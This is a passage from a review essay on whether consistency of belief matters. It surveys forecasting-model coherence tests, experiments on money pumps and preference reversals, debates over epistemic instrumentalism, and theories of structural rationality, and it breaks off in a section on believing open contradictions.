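Repairing inconsistencies worked better in a 2026 test of nine newer systems on 1,430 questions. *The best forecasters agree with themselves*, by FutureSearch, a company that builds forecasting systems, reports that more consistent systems were generally more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.85. Repairs improved all nine, but only four of the improvements were statistically significant, and the largest was 0.0031 on the Brier score. FutureSearch also used a broader standard of consistency than the laws of probability. In its example, a system gives an 8% chance that Russia will invade a European country other than Ukraine, and a 7% chance that it will invade Austria. These forecasts obey those laws, but they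 imply an absurdly high chance, about 88%, that any such invasion would include Austria. A language model looked for problems like this and corrected them, so the improvement may have come partly from the model's knowledge of the world.

Gorur, Rago and Toni (2025), in *Argumentatively Coherent Judgmental Forecasting*, used another broad standard, that a forecast should agree with the balance of the arguments the forecaster accepts. They discarded language-model forecasts that failed this test. One model, GPT-4o-mini, was right on 69% of all 2,923 items and on 80% of the 1,716 that remained. The discarded items may have been harder, so the result doesn't show that coherence would have improved the model's forecasts.

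### Looking for people who lose money

There is much less evidence about whether incoherence harms people in practice. Arkes and colleagues searched for studies in which people lost something because they were incoherent. They began with the money pump, which resembles a Dutch book but exploits preferences instead of credences.

Suppose Lena prefers an apple to a banana, a banana to a tart, and a tart to an apple. She has an apple and will pay 10p to exchange anything for something she likes better. A trader can sell her the tart, then the banana, then the apple. She now has what she started with and is 30p poorer, and the trader can begin again. Arkes and colleagues looked through 107 articles and found no one who had been continually exploited in this way.

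This provides little evidence about inconsistent beliefs. The search covered only articles that mentioned money pumps or Dutch books together with transitivity, the requirement that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. It could therefore have missed a study in which people lost bets because their credences were incoherent.

Other searches also found little. One concerned framing, the tendency to choose differently when the same options are presented as losses rather than gains. It found only a few negotiation studies, which measured cost indirectly. In these, people who thought in terms of losses usually reached fewer agreements, but the two sides sometimes earned more in total. Another search, of 200 publications, found no cases of people ending up worse off because an extra option had reversed their preference between two others.

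Some of these reversals are sensible. Arkes and colleagues borrow an example from the economist Amartya Sen, in which a polite dinner guest leaves the last apple in the basket but would take one if there were two. This breaks a standard rule of consistent choice, but he gives up only an apple that he would rather leave for someone else.

### How quickly people learn from exploitation

The best evidence that inconsistency has a cost comes from experiments on preference reversals. In 1971, Lichtenstein and Slovic offered people two gambles. One gave a 35/36 chance of winning $4 and a 1/36 chance of losing $1. The other gave an 11/36 chance of winning $16 and a 25/36 chance of losing $1.50. Both are worth about $3.85 on average. Many people preferred to play the safer gamble but put a higher price on the riskier one.

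This pattern can cost them money. Suppose a man values the safer gamble at $3 and the riskier one at $5, but would rather play the safer one. A trader sells him the riskier gamble for $5, swaps it for the safer one, and then buys the safer one back for $3. The man has lost $2 and owns neither gamble.

Arkes and colleagues found 1,036 articles on preference reversals and related inconsistencies, but only four that tested whether people lost money because of them. These were by Berg, Dickhaut and O'Brien in 1985 (not the Berg who surveyed economists), Chu and Chu in 1990, Cherry, Crocker and Shogren in 2003, and Cherry and Shogren in 2007. In each case, the experimenters exploited people's reversals and recorded how they responded:

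| Experiment | What happened after exploitation |
|---|---|
| Berg, Dickhaut and O'Brien | The average cost of a reversal fell by 39%, but reversals, which were already uncommon, did not become rarer |
| Chu and Chu, at most two exploitative trades | Reversals fell from 39 to 5 |
| Chu and Chu, no limit on trades | Reversals fell from 55 to 1 after three trades |
| Cherry, Crocker and Shogren | The rate of reversals fell from 33% to about half that after three rounds, and below 5% after nine |
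| Cherry and Shogren | Reversals disappeared in 52 of 54 people after three rounds |

Arkes and colleagues conclude that people quickly learn to avoid preference reversals, or at least to make far fewer of them. That is a fair reading of these experiments, and it makes endless money pumps implausible. But the participants learned because their inconsistency cost them money. Since they became more consistent in response to these losses, the experiments also support the practical account of consistency.

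The experiments also made learning easy, because the same kind of choice came up repeatedly and a trader made the losses obvious. Without a trader, reversals became rarer over a series of auctions in one experiment, but Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2010) found no decline over six pairs of gambles for real money. People may have little chance to learn from decisions they make only once or twice, such as whether to have an operation or which house to buy.

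The lack of other evidence proves little because, as Arkes and colleagues acknowledge, researchers may have thought the costs too obvious to test, or may have found none and been unable to publish the result. Only about 0.4% of the articles on reversals measured costs. This gap is awkward for anyone who thinks consistency matters only because it helps people get what they want, since its value would then depend on effects that few researchers have measured.

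### Costs of inconsistent beliefs

The reversal studies concern preferences, and a person can reverse a preference without having incoherent credences. For example, the people who priced the two gambles knew the exact odds of each. Their losses are at most indirect evidence about inconsistent beliefs.

To check for studies they had missed, Arkes and colleagues wrote to a mailing list of about 1,000 researchers. They received ten suggestions and thought one deserved a closer look. In that study, Bonini, Tentori and Osherson (2004) asked people how they would bet in imaginary situations. People's answers violated the rule that two things cannot be more probable together than either is alone. Tversky and Kahneman had found a similar result with real payoffs in 1983.

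A mistake of this kind can leave people worse off even when nobody is trying to exploit it. Suppose someone can win £10 by betting either on rain tomorrow or on both rain and a delayed train. If the chance of rain is 50% and the chance of both is 20%, choosing the second bet costs them £3 on average. Arkes and colleagues give these studies little weight because neither tested whether people would keep making the mistake once someone exploited it. But even if people would eventually stop, the mistake leaves them worse off until they do.

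The survey of economists covered a real decision, whether to have a PSA test, and 46% of the men had taken one. Inconsistent beliefs made almost no difference to whether a man had taken the test, whereas a doctor's influence raised the estimated chance by 27 percentage points. Only 46 of 128 men said they had weighed the pros and cons.

Berg and colleagues take the lack of any effect as a sign that inconsistency may not be harmful. But if most of the men relied on a doctor, the survey shows only that inconsistent beliefs do little harm to people who don't use them. The survey also didn't measure whether having the test made the men better off, so it could not have detected harm directly.

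Some evidence even suggests that inconsistency can help people earn more money. Arkes and colleagues describe an experiment by Berg, Eckel and Johnson (2011), who gave more than 800 people 72 problems about money. Those whose choices were inconsistent over time and violated expected utility theory earned more on average, even after the researchers allowed for income, success in school and attitudes to risk. Again, the experiment concerned preferences, and the same behaviour might lose money in a different set of problems.

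Mellers and colleagues report a reply to critics who dismiss laboratory tests of coherence as artificial, which is that doctors, judges and other professionals make the same mistakes in familiar tasks on which their reputations depend. This suggests that the mistakes are common, which is a good reason to take them seriously, but it doesn't show how much harm they do.

Studies of everyday life could provide better evidence. Parker and Fischhoff (2005) found that people who did badly on a set of judgement and decision problems were more likely to take harmful risks. But Arkes and colleagues point out that the study did not link incoherence in particular to worse outcomes. A better test would follow people with similar knowledge and ability but more or less coherent beliefs, and compare their outcomes.

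## Whether norms of belief depend on the believer's goals

Even if better studies showed that people with inconsistent beliefs get less of what they want, that would not settle why people ought to avoid inconsistency. A useful norm can also have authority that does not depend on its usefulness, as many people think the norm of keeping promises does. Epistemic instrumentalists deny that norms of belief have this independent authority.

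### Goals in the norm or behind it

Côté-Bouchard distinguishes two views that philosophers often conflate. Norm-instrumentalism concerns what the norms require, and holds that being epistemically rational consists in taking the means to one's epistemic ends, such as believing truths and avoiding errors. Source-instrumentalism concerns the norms' authority, and holds that people have reason to follow them because, and only to the extent that, doing so serves their ends, whatever they are.

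Norm-instrumentalists include the believer's goal in the norm of consistency: "If you want the truth about a question, do not hold contradictory beliefs about it." Someone with no interest in the question cannot break this norm. For source-instrumentalists, the norm can simply be "Do not hold contradictory beliefs." Anyone who believes a contradiction breaks it, but whether they have any reason to follow it depends on what they want.

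Neither view implies the other. The philosopher David Papineau includes the goal of truth in the norms but thinks our reasons to follow them come partly from morality. Conversely, someone could accept a duty to avoid incoherence that doesn't mention goals, yet think people have reason to fulfil it only because doing so serves their goals. The claim that consistency matters only as a means to our goals requires source-instrumentalism.

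One attraction of instrumentalism is that it needs only the familiar relation between means and ends. The philosopher W. V. Quine called the study of how we ought to believe "a branch of engineering". Christopher Cowie adds an argument from coincidence. Intrinsicalists think it is a basic fact that we ought to follow our evidence, but they also accept that following it is extremely useful. Cowie finds it suspicious that the same habits would be both useful and required for an unrelated reason. But health is both useful and good in itself, and few people find that suspicious.

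### Kelly's objection

The best-known objection comes from Thomas Kelly's "Epistemic Rationality as Instrumental Rationality" (2003). *Normativity in cases of Epistemic Indifference* (Müller and Díaz 2025) quotes the passage. Kelly writes that he does not care whether Bertrand Russell was left-handed, and that none of his goals depends on it. If he nevertheless stumbles on strong evidence that Russell was left-handed, he has strong reasons to believe it, the same reasons he would have had if he had gone looking for the evidence.

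Other people would rather not know the answer to a question. In Côté-Bouchard's version of another of Kelly's cases, Max has missed the last episode of his favourite series and wants to watch it that evening without knowing how it ends. A colleague announces that one of the characters dies. Max seems to have excellent reason to believe this, even though believing it spoils his evening.

The argument has three premises:

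1. If instrumentalism is true, people have an epistemic reason to believe a claim only if believing it would serve one of their goals.
2. Some people have strong evidence for a claim although believing it would serve none of their goals.
3. These people still have an epistemic reason to believe it.

If all three are true, instrumentalism is false. Côté-Bouchard points out that the objection also applies to norm-instrumentalism, which has fewer ways to answer it. A source-instrumentalist can appeal to any goal the belief might serve, such as Max's wish to get on with his colleagues, but a norm-instrumentalist can appeal only to epistemic goals, and Max has none that the belief would serve.

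### A contradiction that doesn't matter

Kelly's cases involve evidence for a single claim. The corresponding case for consistency is the man who believes two atlases that give different lengths for the same river. The question is whether he has a reason to resolve the conflict if he notices it.

He could resolve it by finding out how long the river is, but it is hard to believe he ought to spend an afternoon in a library on a question he doesn't care about. Whether to investigate a question plausibly does depend on a person's goals. He could also stop believing both figures, which takes no effort, and most people would probably say he has some reason to do so.

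If Kelly is right, he does have a reason, but that reason may come entirely from the evidence, which cannot support both beliefs. Kelly's objection could therefore refute instrumentalism without showing that consistency matters for its own sake. It also gives Nadia no reason to change her beliefs about her book, since her evidence supports all of them.

### Truth as useful for any goal

Hilary Kornblith argues in "Epistemic Normativity" (1993) that no one with goals can be indifferent to truth. To choose between two toasters, a person has to work out the results of buying each, decide how much those results matter, and calculate which choice is better. True beliefs will lead them to the toaster that suits them better, whatever they want from a toaster.

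This explains why everyone who makes decisions needs some consistency, since contradictory beliefs like Tom's about the last train favour different choices. But the argument covers only beliefs that might affect a decision. Hannon and Woodard, in *The Construction of Epistemic Normativity*, imagine someone who decides, without counting, that Central Park has 1,765,920 blades of grass. We want to criticise this person, but it is hard to see which of their goals the belief will frustrate.

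Mark Schroeder suggests that no belief is completely isolated. A mistake about the number of Jupiter's moons could lead Mary to other mistakes, and those to still others, until she has trouble buying shoes. Steglich-Petersen, in *Epistemic instrumentalism, permissibility, and reasons for belief*, repeats Tristram McPherson's reply that almost anything we do has some tiny chance of affecting almost any goal, and that we don't usually count such chances as reasons.

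Even if we counted them, they would be too weak. Kelly's evidence that Russell was left-handed seems to give him as strong a reason for belief as he has on matters he cares about, yet the chance that this belief will ever help him is minute. Contradictions may be even less likely to spread than Schroeder supposes, because people draw few conclusions from what they believe and often keep conflicting beliefs in separate fragments.

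### Following a general policy

Adam Leite, and Kornblith on some interpretations, judge general policies of belief by their usefulness, rather than single beliefs. Côté-Bouchard compares this with rule-utilitarianism, the view that an act is right if it follows rules that generally produce the most happiness. Believing what the evidence supports may not help Max this morning, but a policy of doing so serves his goals over the years. If he made exceptions, he might also lose the habit and not have it when a lot was at stake.

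Leite's approach fits consistency quite well. When people notice a contradiction, they usually cannot tell whether it will ever matter, and working that out may take longer than giving up a belief. They are therefore probably better off with a policy of doing so whenever they notice a contradiction. Searching for contradictions would take far too long to be worthwhile. The approach thus supports the limited norm that is realistic for people with limited time.

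Hannon and Woodard object that it is odd to follow a rule when one reasonably believes that doing so will help nobody. It would be like following a map that one expects to be wrong about the road ahead, just because it is usually right. If we allow exceptions, we must again ask what each belief is good for. A defender could answer that people are bad at recognising the exceptions. They often are, but the man with the atlases could hardly be wrong that the river has nothing to do with his life.

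### Permission instead of obligation

Steglich-Petersen rejects the premise that Kelly and Max have a reason to believe what their evidence supports. On this view, evidence by itself only makes a belief permissible. One argument for this comes from Daniel Whiting. Evidence that some cakes are burning is also evidence that the cakes are burning or Tolstoy wrote *Great Expectations*, and for endlessly many other claims of this kind. Nobody is obliged to go through them all forming beliefs. So a person may believe a claim if and only if they have adequate evidence for it, but even then they need not believe it.

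A positive reason to believe something requires a reason to want the truth about it. Steglich-Petersen gives the example of someone about to spread a chemical on their lawn. They have a strong reason to find out whether the chemical harms the environment, so evidence that it does gives them a reason to believe that it does. The strength of this reason depends on how important it is to find out and on how probable the evidence makes the claim. Tom likewise has a strong reason to form a true belief about the last train, but Kelly has no comparable reason to form one about Russell's hand.

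This answers Kelly's own cases but works less well for the man with the atlases. He cannot have adequate evidence for both lengths, so at least one of his beliefs is impermissible. Anyone who thinks the permission depends on goals still has to explain why the man may not hold both beliefs.

Steglich-Petersen derives the permission from a general requirement to fit one's means to one's aims. People ought to ensure that, if they hold a belief with the aim of getting the truth, they base it on adequate evidence. The man reads atlases idly and has no such aim, so he meets this requirement. To explain what is still wrong with unsupported beliefs like his, Steglich-Petersen says that evolution selected the mechanisms that regulate our beliefs because they tended to produce true ones. An unsupported belief about a trivial matter fails by that standard, but the failure is insignificant and we are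 all often guilty of it.

That seems a fair description of how much the man's contradiction matters, but it no longer explains the fault in terms of his goals. Willoughby (2022), in *Embedded Epistemic Instrumentalism*, criticises another theory that appeals to the function of belief by pointing out that our bodies also evolved to store fat, which gives nobody a reason to do so if they would rather not.

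Steglich-Petersen also denies that wanting something is enough to give a person a reason to pursue it. Wanting to burn down a neighbour's house, for example, does not give someone a reason to buy petrol. If so, a person's reasons to believe depend on the goals they ought to have, and some of those goals may not depend on what they want. Côté-Bouchard notes that instrumentalists often assume that goals create reasons. If goals don't create reasons, even a proof that consistency serves every goal would not show why anyone ought to be consistent.

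### Many goals served in many ways

Willoughby thinks other instrumentalists were wrong to look for one way in which following epistemic norms is always useful. Following them helps people in many ways, such as finding food, carrying out long-term plans, earning trust and not making those around them uncomfortable. Willoughby calls following epistemic norms an embedded goal, one that people have an interest in achieving because it promotes so many others.

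On this view, consistency is like health. Almost everyone has reasons to be healthy, including people who never think about it, because illness would interfere with most of what they want to do. Someone can also have an embedded goal without having the relevant concepts. A child who wants to win a game of chess has reason to control the centre without having heard of the idea. Similarly, young children could have reasons to avoid contradictions before they know what a contradiction is.

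Willoughby replies that Max has plenty of ordinary reasons to believe his colleague. If Max refused to believe him, the colleague might feel distrusted, get angry or lose respect for Max. But Willoughby accepts that a simplified Max, whose only goal is to believe that the character survived, would have no epistemic reason to believe otherwise. He thinks philosophers who disagree are following a useful habit of treating epistemic reasons as universal, which goes wrong only in very strange cases.

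Willoughby's account explains well why the norm against believing contradictions feels universal. People who contradict themselves risk failed plans, lost bets and a reputation for unreliability, so almost everyone has some reason to avoid contradictions. Willoughby treats the usefulness of epistemic norms as uncontroversial. That is plausible for the norm of following the evidence, but how strong a reason people have to be consistent is uncertain, because researchers have hardly measured how much inconsistent beliefs harm people.

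The man with the atlases is also a harder case than the simplified Max. He has the usual range of goals, and only his beliefs about the river have no bearing on them. Giving up those beliefs would bring him closer to the embedded goal of following epistemic norms, but not to any of the goals that make the embedded one worth having. Similarly, a vegetable that had no effect on health would not be healthy just because it was a vegetable. Willoughby could say that the man has no reason to change his beliefs and that our feeling that he does comes from the same habit of thought. But this case is ordinary, so it is less clear why we should distrust our judgement about it.

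### The goals of communities

Michelle Dyke argues that norms of belief depend on the goals of groups. A community has an interest in sharing accurate information and develops standards of reasoning that serve it. On Dyke's view, people have reason to follow these standards because they belong to the community, whatever their own goals are. Willoughby objects that belonging to a group does not generally give people reasons to pursue its goals. If someone's community has sexist aims, that is no reason for them to promote those aims.

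Hannon and Woodard give up the claim that everyone always has a reason to follow epistemic norms. They argue that "epistemic norms are in force because they are enforced". On their account, people must rely on others for some of what they need to know, and this works only if others form their beliefs responsibly. Communities therefore teach shared rules, praise those who follow them, and criticise or stop trusting those who do not.

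Hannon and Woodard distinguish two ways a norm could be universal. A norm is inescapable if it applies to people whatever they want, so that others can properly criticise them for breaking it. It is strongly categorical if it also gives everyone a reason to comply. They think that epistemic norms are inescapable but not strongly categorical. Someone who cares nothing for truth or for other people's trust may have no reason to follow the evidence, but we can still say that they ought to. This view denies that people always have a reason to do what they ought to do.

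One norm they discuss is that people should avoid beliefs they recognise as inconsistent. A community has a clear reason to enforce this norm. If the man with the atlases tells one pupil that the river is 900 kilometres long and another that it is 1,100, he misleads at least one of them. But readers benefit when Nadia says that her book probably contains mistakes, so they have no interest in making her withdraw the warning or the claims. Social instrumentalism can therefore explain a norm that forbids direct contradictions but permits Nadia's preface.

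It can also explain why consistency might seem valuable for its own sake. Hannon and Woodard borrow an idea from Bernard Williams, who argued that people will be reliable informants only if they value accuracy and sincerity for their own sake. If people were careful only when it benefited them, others could not rely on them. A community may therefore do best if its members come to dislike contradictions without asking what purpose avoiding them serves.

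The account is weaker as an answer to the man himself. Suppose he never mentions the river to anyone. The norm still applies to him, but if he asks why he should follow it, Hannon and Woodard may have to say that he has no reason to. On their view, consistency is a means to goals that people have together, and it may serve none of a particular person's goals.

### What laypeople judge

Kelly relies on a judgement that he expects others to share. Müller and Díaz tested whether people outside philosophy do, in an online survey of 189 Americans and a second survey of 301 others. Each participant read one of three stories:

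- Nancy does not care what Delaware's state beverage is. A very reliable friend tells her that it is milk.
- Francine has no interest in where the trees in a park came from. She sees a sign stating that a family called Wagner gave one of them to the city.
- Romy does not care what the 323rd entry in the phone directory of Wichita, Kansas, is. She overhears a stranger with a directory shout that it is Alfred Jules Ayer.

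Participants first answered true-or-false questions about the story. In both surveys, 58% rejected at least one of the conditions Kelly builds into such cases. More than a third thought the woman would prefer a true belief on the matter to a false one (69 people in the first survey and 106 in the second). Some thought a true belief would serve another of her goals (24 and 61), and others thought she lacked reliable information (50 and 65).

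The main results cover the 88 people in the first survey and the 152 in the second who agreed that she was not interested, had no preference for truth on the matter and had reliable information. They rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The average for "she ought to believe it" was 5.50 in the first survey and 5.63 in the second, so most of them seem to share Kelly's judgement.

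Participants also rated statements based on the instrumentalists' replies and on the view that the authority of evidence is a basic fact. The table gives the average rating of each and its correlation with the rating of "she ought to believe it":

| Statement | First survey: rating | First survey: correlation | Second survey: rating | Second survey: correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She should want to believe in line with the information | 4.99 | 0.55 | 4.70 | 0.39 |
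| Her community values trustworthy testimony (first survey) or members who follow the information (second) | 5.69 | 0.37 | 4.05 | 0.14 |
| Ignoring the information could lead her to bad decisions | 4.32 | 0.05 | – | – |
| Ignoring it could lead to other false beliefs | 3.93 | 0.13 | – | – |
| It is a fact that she ought to follow it, whatever anyone prefers | 4.39 | 0.38 | 4.82 | 0.27 |

When Müller and Díaz analysed the statements together, only the statement about what she should want predicted whether people thought she ought to believe the claim. They conclude that people agree most with instrumentalists such as Cowie and Steglich-Petersen, who appeal to the goals a person ought to have. The replies based on Kornblith and Schroeder found little support, since people who expected bad decisions or further errors were hardly more likely to think she ought to believe the claim.

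But an intrinsicalist would also say that Nancy should want to follow her evidence, because she ought to follow it anyway. Müller and Díaz consider this interpretation and reply that people agreed less with the statement about a basic fact. They did in the first survey, but in the second that statement's average rating was slightly higher, at 4.82 against 4.70. The surveys therefore do not show which of the two views people hold, if they hold either.

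The first survey also bears on Steglich-Petersen's view that evidence permits belief but doesn't require it. People agreed more strongly that it was appropriate for her to believe the claim (6.00) than that she ought to believe it (5.50), which fits this view. They agreed even more strongly that she had reasons to believe it (6.19), which seems to count against the view. But as Müller and Díaz point out, "reasons" can also mean whatever would explain why she believed it.

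Shared judgements are some evidence for Kelly's premise, since they show that it is not just a product of philosophical training, but they cannot show that it is true. Willoughby would expect the same answers from people who had learned a useful habit of thought and applied it too widely. And because so many participants attributed to the women goals that the stories were meant to exclude, some of those who accepted the set-up may still have had ordinary goals in mind when they answered.

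None of the three stories involved a contradiction. Researchers could describe the man with the two atlases and ask whether he ought to give up one of his beliefs. Even if most people said yes, that would not show why, because they could be concerned about the evidence, other people's trust or consistency itself.

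## Consistency as a requirement in its own right

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* (2023) gives the example of Ravi, who believes that all taxes are illegitimate but that income taxes are legitimate. A left-liberal thinks Ravi has good reasons only for the second belief, an anarcho-capitalist thinks he has good reasons only for the first, and a third person has no view about taxes. All three can agree that something is wrong with holding both beliefs. They can agree on this without knowing what Ravi wants or which belief is false, which suggests that consistency may be required whatever it leads to.

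### A fault in the combination

Ravi falls short of structural rationality, the standard that a person's attitudes should fit together. Writers often call this fit "coherence", which here covers more than obeying the laws of probability. They contrast structural rationality with substantive rationality, which means responding correctly to reasons. For beliefs, those reasons are mainly evidence.

Someone can fail by one standard and not the other. Suppose a baseball fan believes that the Orioles will win today because she overestimates how strongly her evidence supports this, but her beliefs are consistent with each other. We can criticise Ravi just by knowing what he believes, but to criticise her we also need to know what her evidence is.

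Broome thinks that structural rationality is the only kind. In his best-known example, Lois has a piece of fish that contains salmonella, though she has no way of knowing this. The salmonella is a decisive reason not to eat the fish, but eating it would not be irrational. Broome concludes that rationality depends only on what is in a person's mind, and so cannot consist in responding to reasons. His critics reply that rationality requires people to respond only to the reasons their evidence makes available, and Lois has no evidence of the salmonella.

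Worsnip accepts both kinds of rationality and denies that either can explain the other. Fogal and Worsnip (2021) argue in *Which Reasons?* that structural rationality is not a matter of responding to reasons of any kind. If they are right, Ravi's evidence cannot fully explain what is wrong with his beliefs.

### Which belief has to go?

Suppose Ali believes that he is Superman and that Superman can fly. If rationality required people to believe whatever follows from their existing beliefs, Ali would have to believe that he can fly. If he also had a reason to do what rationality requires, he would have a reason for one absurd belief just because he held another. Broome pointed out that if beliefs could support whatever follows from them in this way, every belief would make itself reasonable, because every claim follows from itself.

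Broome and Worsnip avoid this result by applying the requirement to the combination of beliefs. Philosophers call such a requirement "wide-scope". A "narrow-scope" requirement applies to one attitude and takes effect when the person has another. For contradictory beliefs, the two versions are:

- **Narrow scope:** If you believe a claim, rationality requires you not to believe its negation.
- **Wide scope:** Rationality requires that you do not believe both a claim and its negation.

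The difference matters for a visitor who believes both that the museum opens on Mondays and that it doesn't. On the narrow version, each belief requires her to drop the other, so she would have to give up both, even if a good guidebook strongly supported one of them. On the wide version, she can give up either one and can use the evidence to decide which.

Defenders of narrow scope object that the options are not always equally good. Someone who believes an argument's premises but not its conclusion should usually accept the conclusion. It would be odd to give up the premises just because one had not yet drawn the conclusion. Supporters of wide scope answer that separate rules govern what people may base their beliefs on. The objection is in any case weaker against a ban on contradictory beliefs, since neither of the visitor's beliefs is a premise for the other.

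Neta, in a paper also called *Coherence*, distinguishes this ban on a combination of beliefs from a ban on believing a single self-contradictory claim, such as "the museum opens on Mondays and does not open on Mondays". Anyone who believes that claim has only one belief to give up. Tom relies on one departure time when he thinks about it in the afternoon and on another in the evening. If he never combines them into one claim, he breaks only the ban on holding the two beliefs together.

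The consistency requirement that Broome and Worsnip defend mainly concerns conflicts as plain as Ravi's. Broome allows for conflicts that people lack the logical ability to detect, and Worsnip has argued that the author in the preface paradox is not structurally irrational.

### What reason is there to comply?

In a 2005 paper, Kolodny asked "Why be rational?" The question makes little sense if being rational means responding to reasons, because nobody needs a further reason to do what their reasons support. But Kiesewetter notes in *Review of Fitting Things Together* that if being rational means having attitudes that fit together, it is an open question whether anyone has a reason to be rational.

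Some philosophers argue that we have a reason to be structurally rational because it makes other goods possible, such as governing one's own life or being intelligible to other people. They have to show that every breach of rationality threatens the good in question and that everyone has a reason to want that good. But the man who believes that the same river has two different lengths governs his life well enough, and his neighbours understand him easily. Neta proposes that a principle is a requirement of rationality only if people who break it need good luck to escape ruin, and the man doesn't seem to need any.

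Others, including Nicholas Southwood, think the reason doesn't derive from anything else. They compare it with morality. H. A. Prichard argued in 1912 that we should not expect a justification for morality from outside it. But critics doubt that the authority of consistency is as self-evident as that of morality. Someone who asks why they should save a drowning child seems to have missed something, whereas the man can reasonably ask why he should worry about the river.

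Joseph Raz raised a problem even for the wide-scope version. Suppose that the museum visitor has a reason to avoid contradicting herself, and that a reason to do something is also a reason for any effective way of doing it. One effective way is to give up the belief that her guidebook supports, so she has some reason to do that. Yet nothing seems to count in favor of giving it up. Some philosophers reject the principle about means, at least in its general form. Daoust suggests instead that a reason against inconsistency need not be a reason for each consistent alternative.

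Kolodny also argues that considerations of coherence have no place in good thinking about what to believe. Daoust (2023) reconstructs the argument in *Coherence, First-Personal Deliberation, and Crossword Puzzles*. When Tom wonders when the last train leaves, a timetable is relevant because it bears on the answer. The fact that a belief would clash with another of his beliefs does not. An offer of money for believing something is irrelevant in the same way, though the money, unlike coherence, would be worth having. If Tom already has conclusive evidence that the train leaves at nine, the thought that coherence also requires this belief adds nothing, and treating it as a further reason would count the evidence twice.

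Worsnip agrees that Tom should not weigh consistency alongside the timetable. He thinks consistency matters earlier, when Tom identifies his options. Tom can believe that the train leaves at nine, believe that it leaves at ten, or suspend judgement, but he should treat believing both as off-limits. In this way, a requirement could guide someone without being a reason for any particular belief. But Kolodny can still say that believing both is off-limits only because no evidence could support it.

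Daoust draws on Susan Haack's comparison between justifying a belief and filling in a crossword. A crossword answer is well supported if it fits both its clue and the answers that cross it. Similarly, how well a belief fits a person's other beliefs may be part of how well their evidence supports it. If so, Kolodny was wrong to exclude coherence from deliberation, but consistency also looks less like a separate requirement. *Structural rationality and the separateness of requirements* accepts this result and suggests that requirements of coherence may lack authority on their own but still matter as part of a wider set of norms.

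### Can evidence replace the norm?

Kolodny needs to explain why contradictory beliefs seem wrong if no norm forbids them as such. His explanation runs as follows:

1. People should believe a claim only if their evidence sufficiently supports it.
2. Evidence never sufficiently supports both a claim and its negation.
3. Anyone who believes both therefore has at least one belief they should not have.
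4. This explains what is wrong with contradictory beliefs, so we need no separate norm against them.

The second premise is plausible because a claim and its negation cannot both be more likely than not. This is true even when sources conflict, as when the poster supports one departure time and what the waiter said supports another. If Tom has no reason to trust one more than the other, his evidence as a whole doesn't sufficiently support either time.

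The argument explains why Ravi's critics can fault him before they know which belief is to blame. Similarly, an accountant who finds two entries that cannot both be right knows the books contain an error without knowing where it is. Kiesewetter has built a theory of structural irrationality on this idea. He holds that a combination of attitudes is structurally irrational if it guarantees a failure to respond correctly to reasons, whatever the person's situation. The Orioles fan has also failed to respond correctly, but her belief alone doesn't guarantee this, because someone with better evidence could reasonably hold it.

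The last step is more doubtful. Suppose Ali still thinks he is Superman and that Superman can fly, but now realises, on excellent evidence, that he himself cannot fly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he seems open to a further charge of irrationality. Yet his new belief is well supported, so if evidence is the only standard, his beliefs have improved.

A defender of structural requirements can say that Ali has gained both a well-supported belief and a new fault. Kolodny could say instead that Ali's old fault has become easier to find, because he now has a belief that counts against his fantasy. The second description seems better. Anyone who cared about Ali would be relieved that he knew he couldn't fly, and would hope he drew the obvious conclusion.

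Credences provide a stronger objection. In an example based on one by Staffel, the evidence permits a credence of either 0.60 or 0.61 that it will rain, and so either 0.40 or 0.39 that it will not. Someone who chooses 0.61 for rain and 0.40 for no rain has two permissible credences, but they add up to 1.01. The evidence therefore seems unable to explain what is wrong with holding both.

Kolodny's supporters could deny that evidence ever permits two different credences, or say that it requires an imprecise credence covering the whole range. They could also say that choosing 0.61 for rain changes which credence is permissible for no rain. If none of these replies works, accuracy can still explain the problem, because lowering both credences by 0.005 is certain to reduce the Brier penalty, though only by 0.00005.

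Such a case is much harder to construct for all-or-nothing beliefs. If belief requires a credence above 0.8, the evidence would have to permit both a credence above 0.8 that it will rain and a credence below 0.2. Even people who think the same evidence can permit different credences rarely think it permits credences that far apart. Kolodny's argument therefore works better against a separate norm of consistency for beliefs than against a separate norm of coherence for credences.

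### Evidence about logic and evidence about evidence

Kolodny's second premise would be false if misleading evidence could support both sides of a contradiction. In *The Unity of Evidence and Coherence*, Smithies discusses several cases that seem to come close. In the simplest, an expert tells someone that a logical truth is false. The person's evidence then seems to support something that could not be true. But it doesn't support both the logical truth and its negation. If the person also has a proof of the logical truth, the proof and the expert's testimony count against each other, as Tom's sources do.

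Other cases involve evidence about what one's evidence supports. In an example of Worsnip's that Smithies quotes, Miss Marple and her great-niece Mabel search a mansion after a murder. The clues they find don't point to anyone. Miss Marple, usually an excellent judge of evidence, mistakenly tells Mabel that the clues support believing the vicar did it. Worsnip thinks that Mabel's evidence as a whole still supports having no opinion about whether the vicar did it, but also supports believing that her evidence incriminates him. If she follows her evidence on both questions, she will think she ought to believe the vicar is guilty but won't believe it.

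Christensen imagines someone who has just proved a theorem and then hears from a trusted colleague that a friend has been putting a drug in people's coffee. The drug causes reasoning errors in 99% of those who take it, and they don't notice. The proof is in fact sound, so the laws of probability require a credence of 1 in the theorem. But ignoring the warning seems reckless.

Mabel's problem is an example of level-incoherence, a conflict between what people believe and what they believe they ought to believe. Such a conflict need not be an inconsistency. "The vicar did it" and "my evidence does not support believing that the vicar did it" could both be true, because murderers don't always leave clues. So even if evidence can support both of these claims, that doesn't show that evidence can support both a claim and its negation.

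Kolodny doesn't try to explain every kind of structural irrationality by evidence, so these cases are less of a problem for him than for someone who does. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Structural Rationality* explains, he accepts requirements not to go against one's own judgement about what to believe or do, but rejects requirements of consistency as such. He also denies that people always have a reason to comply with the requirements he accepts.

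Smithies argues that evidence can never mislead people about what it supports. On this view, someone's evidence always makes it certain what that evidence supports, so an ideally rational Mabel would not believe Miss Marple. Smithies explains our contrary intuition by distinguishing ideal standards of rationality from the less demanding ones that suit ordinary people. If this is right, anyone who fully respected the evidence would also avoid every kind of incoherence. But ideal rationality would then require an apprentice to be certain that a famous detective had misread the clues. Kolodny's case against a separate norm of consistency doesn't depend on such a demanding standard.

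### Is it possible to believe an open contradiction?

Perhaps contradictory beliefs seem wrong because nobody can hold them in full awareness. Donald Davidson and several later philosophers have argued that meeting certain standards of rationality is part of what it is to have beliefs. If a shopkeeper calmly told us that the shop was open and that it was closed, we would probably wonder what he meant before concluding that he firmly believed both.

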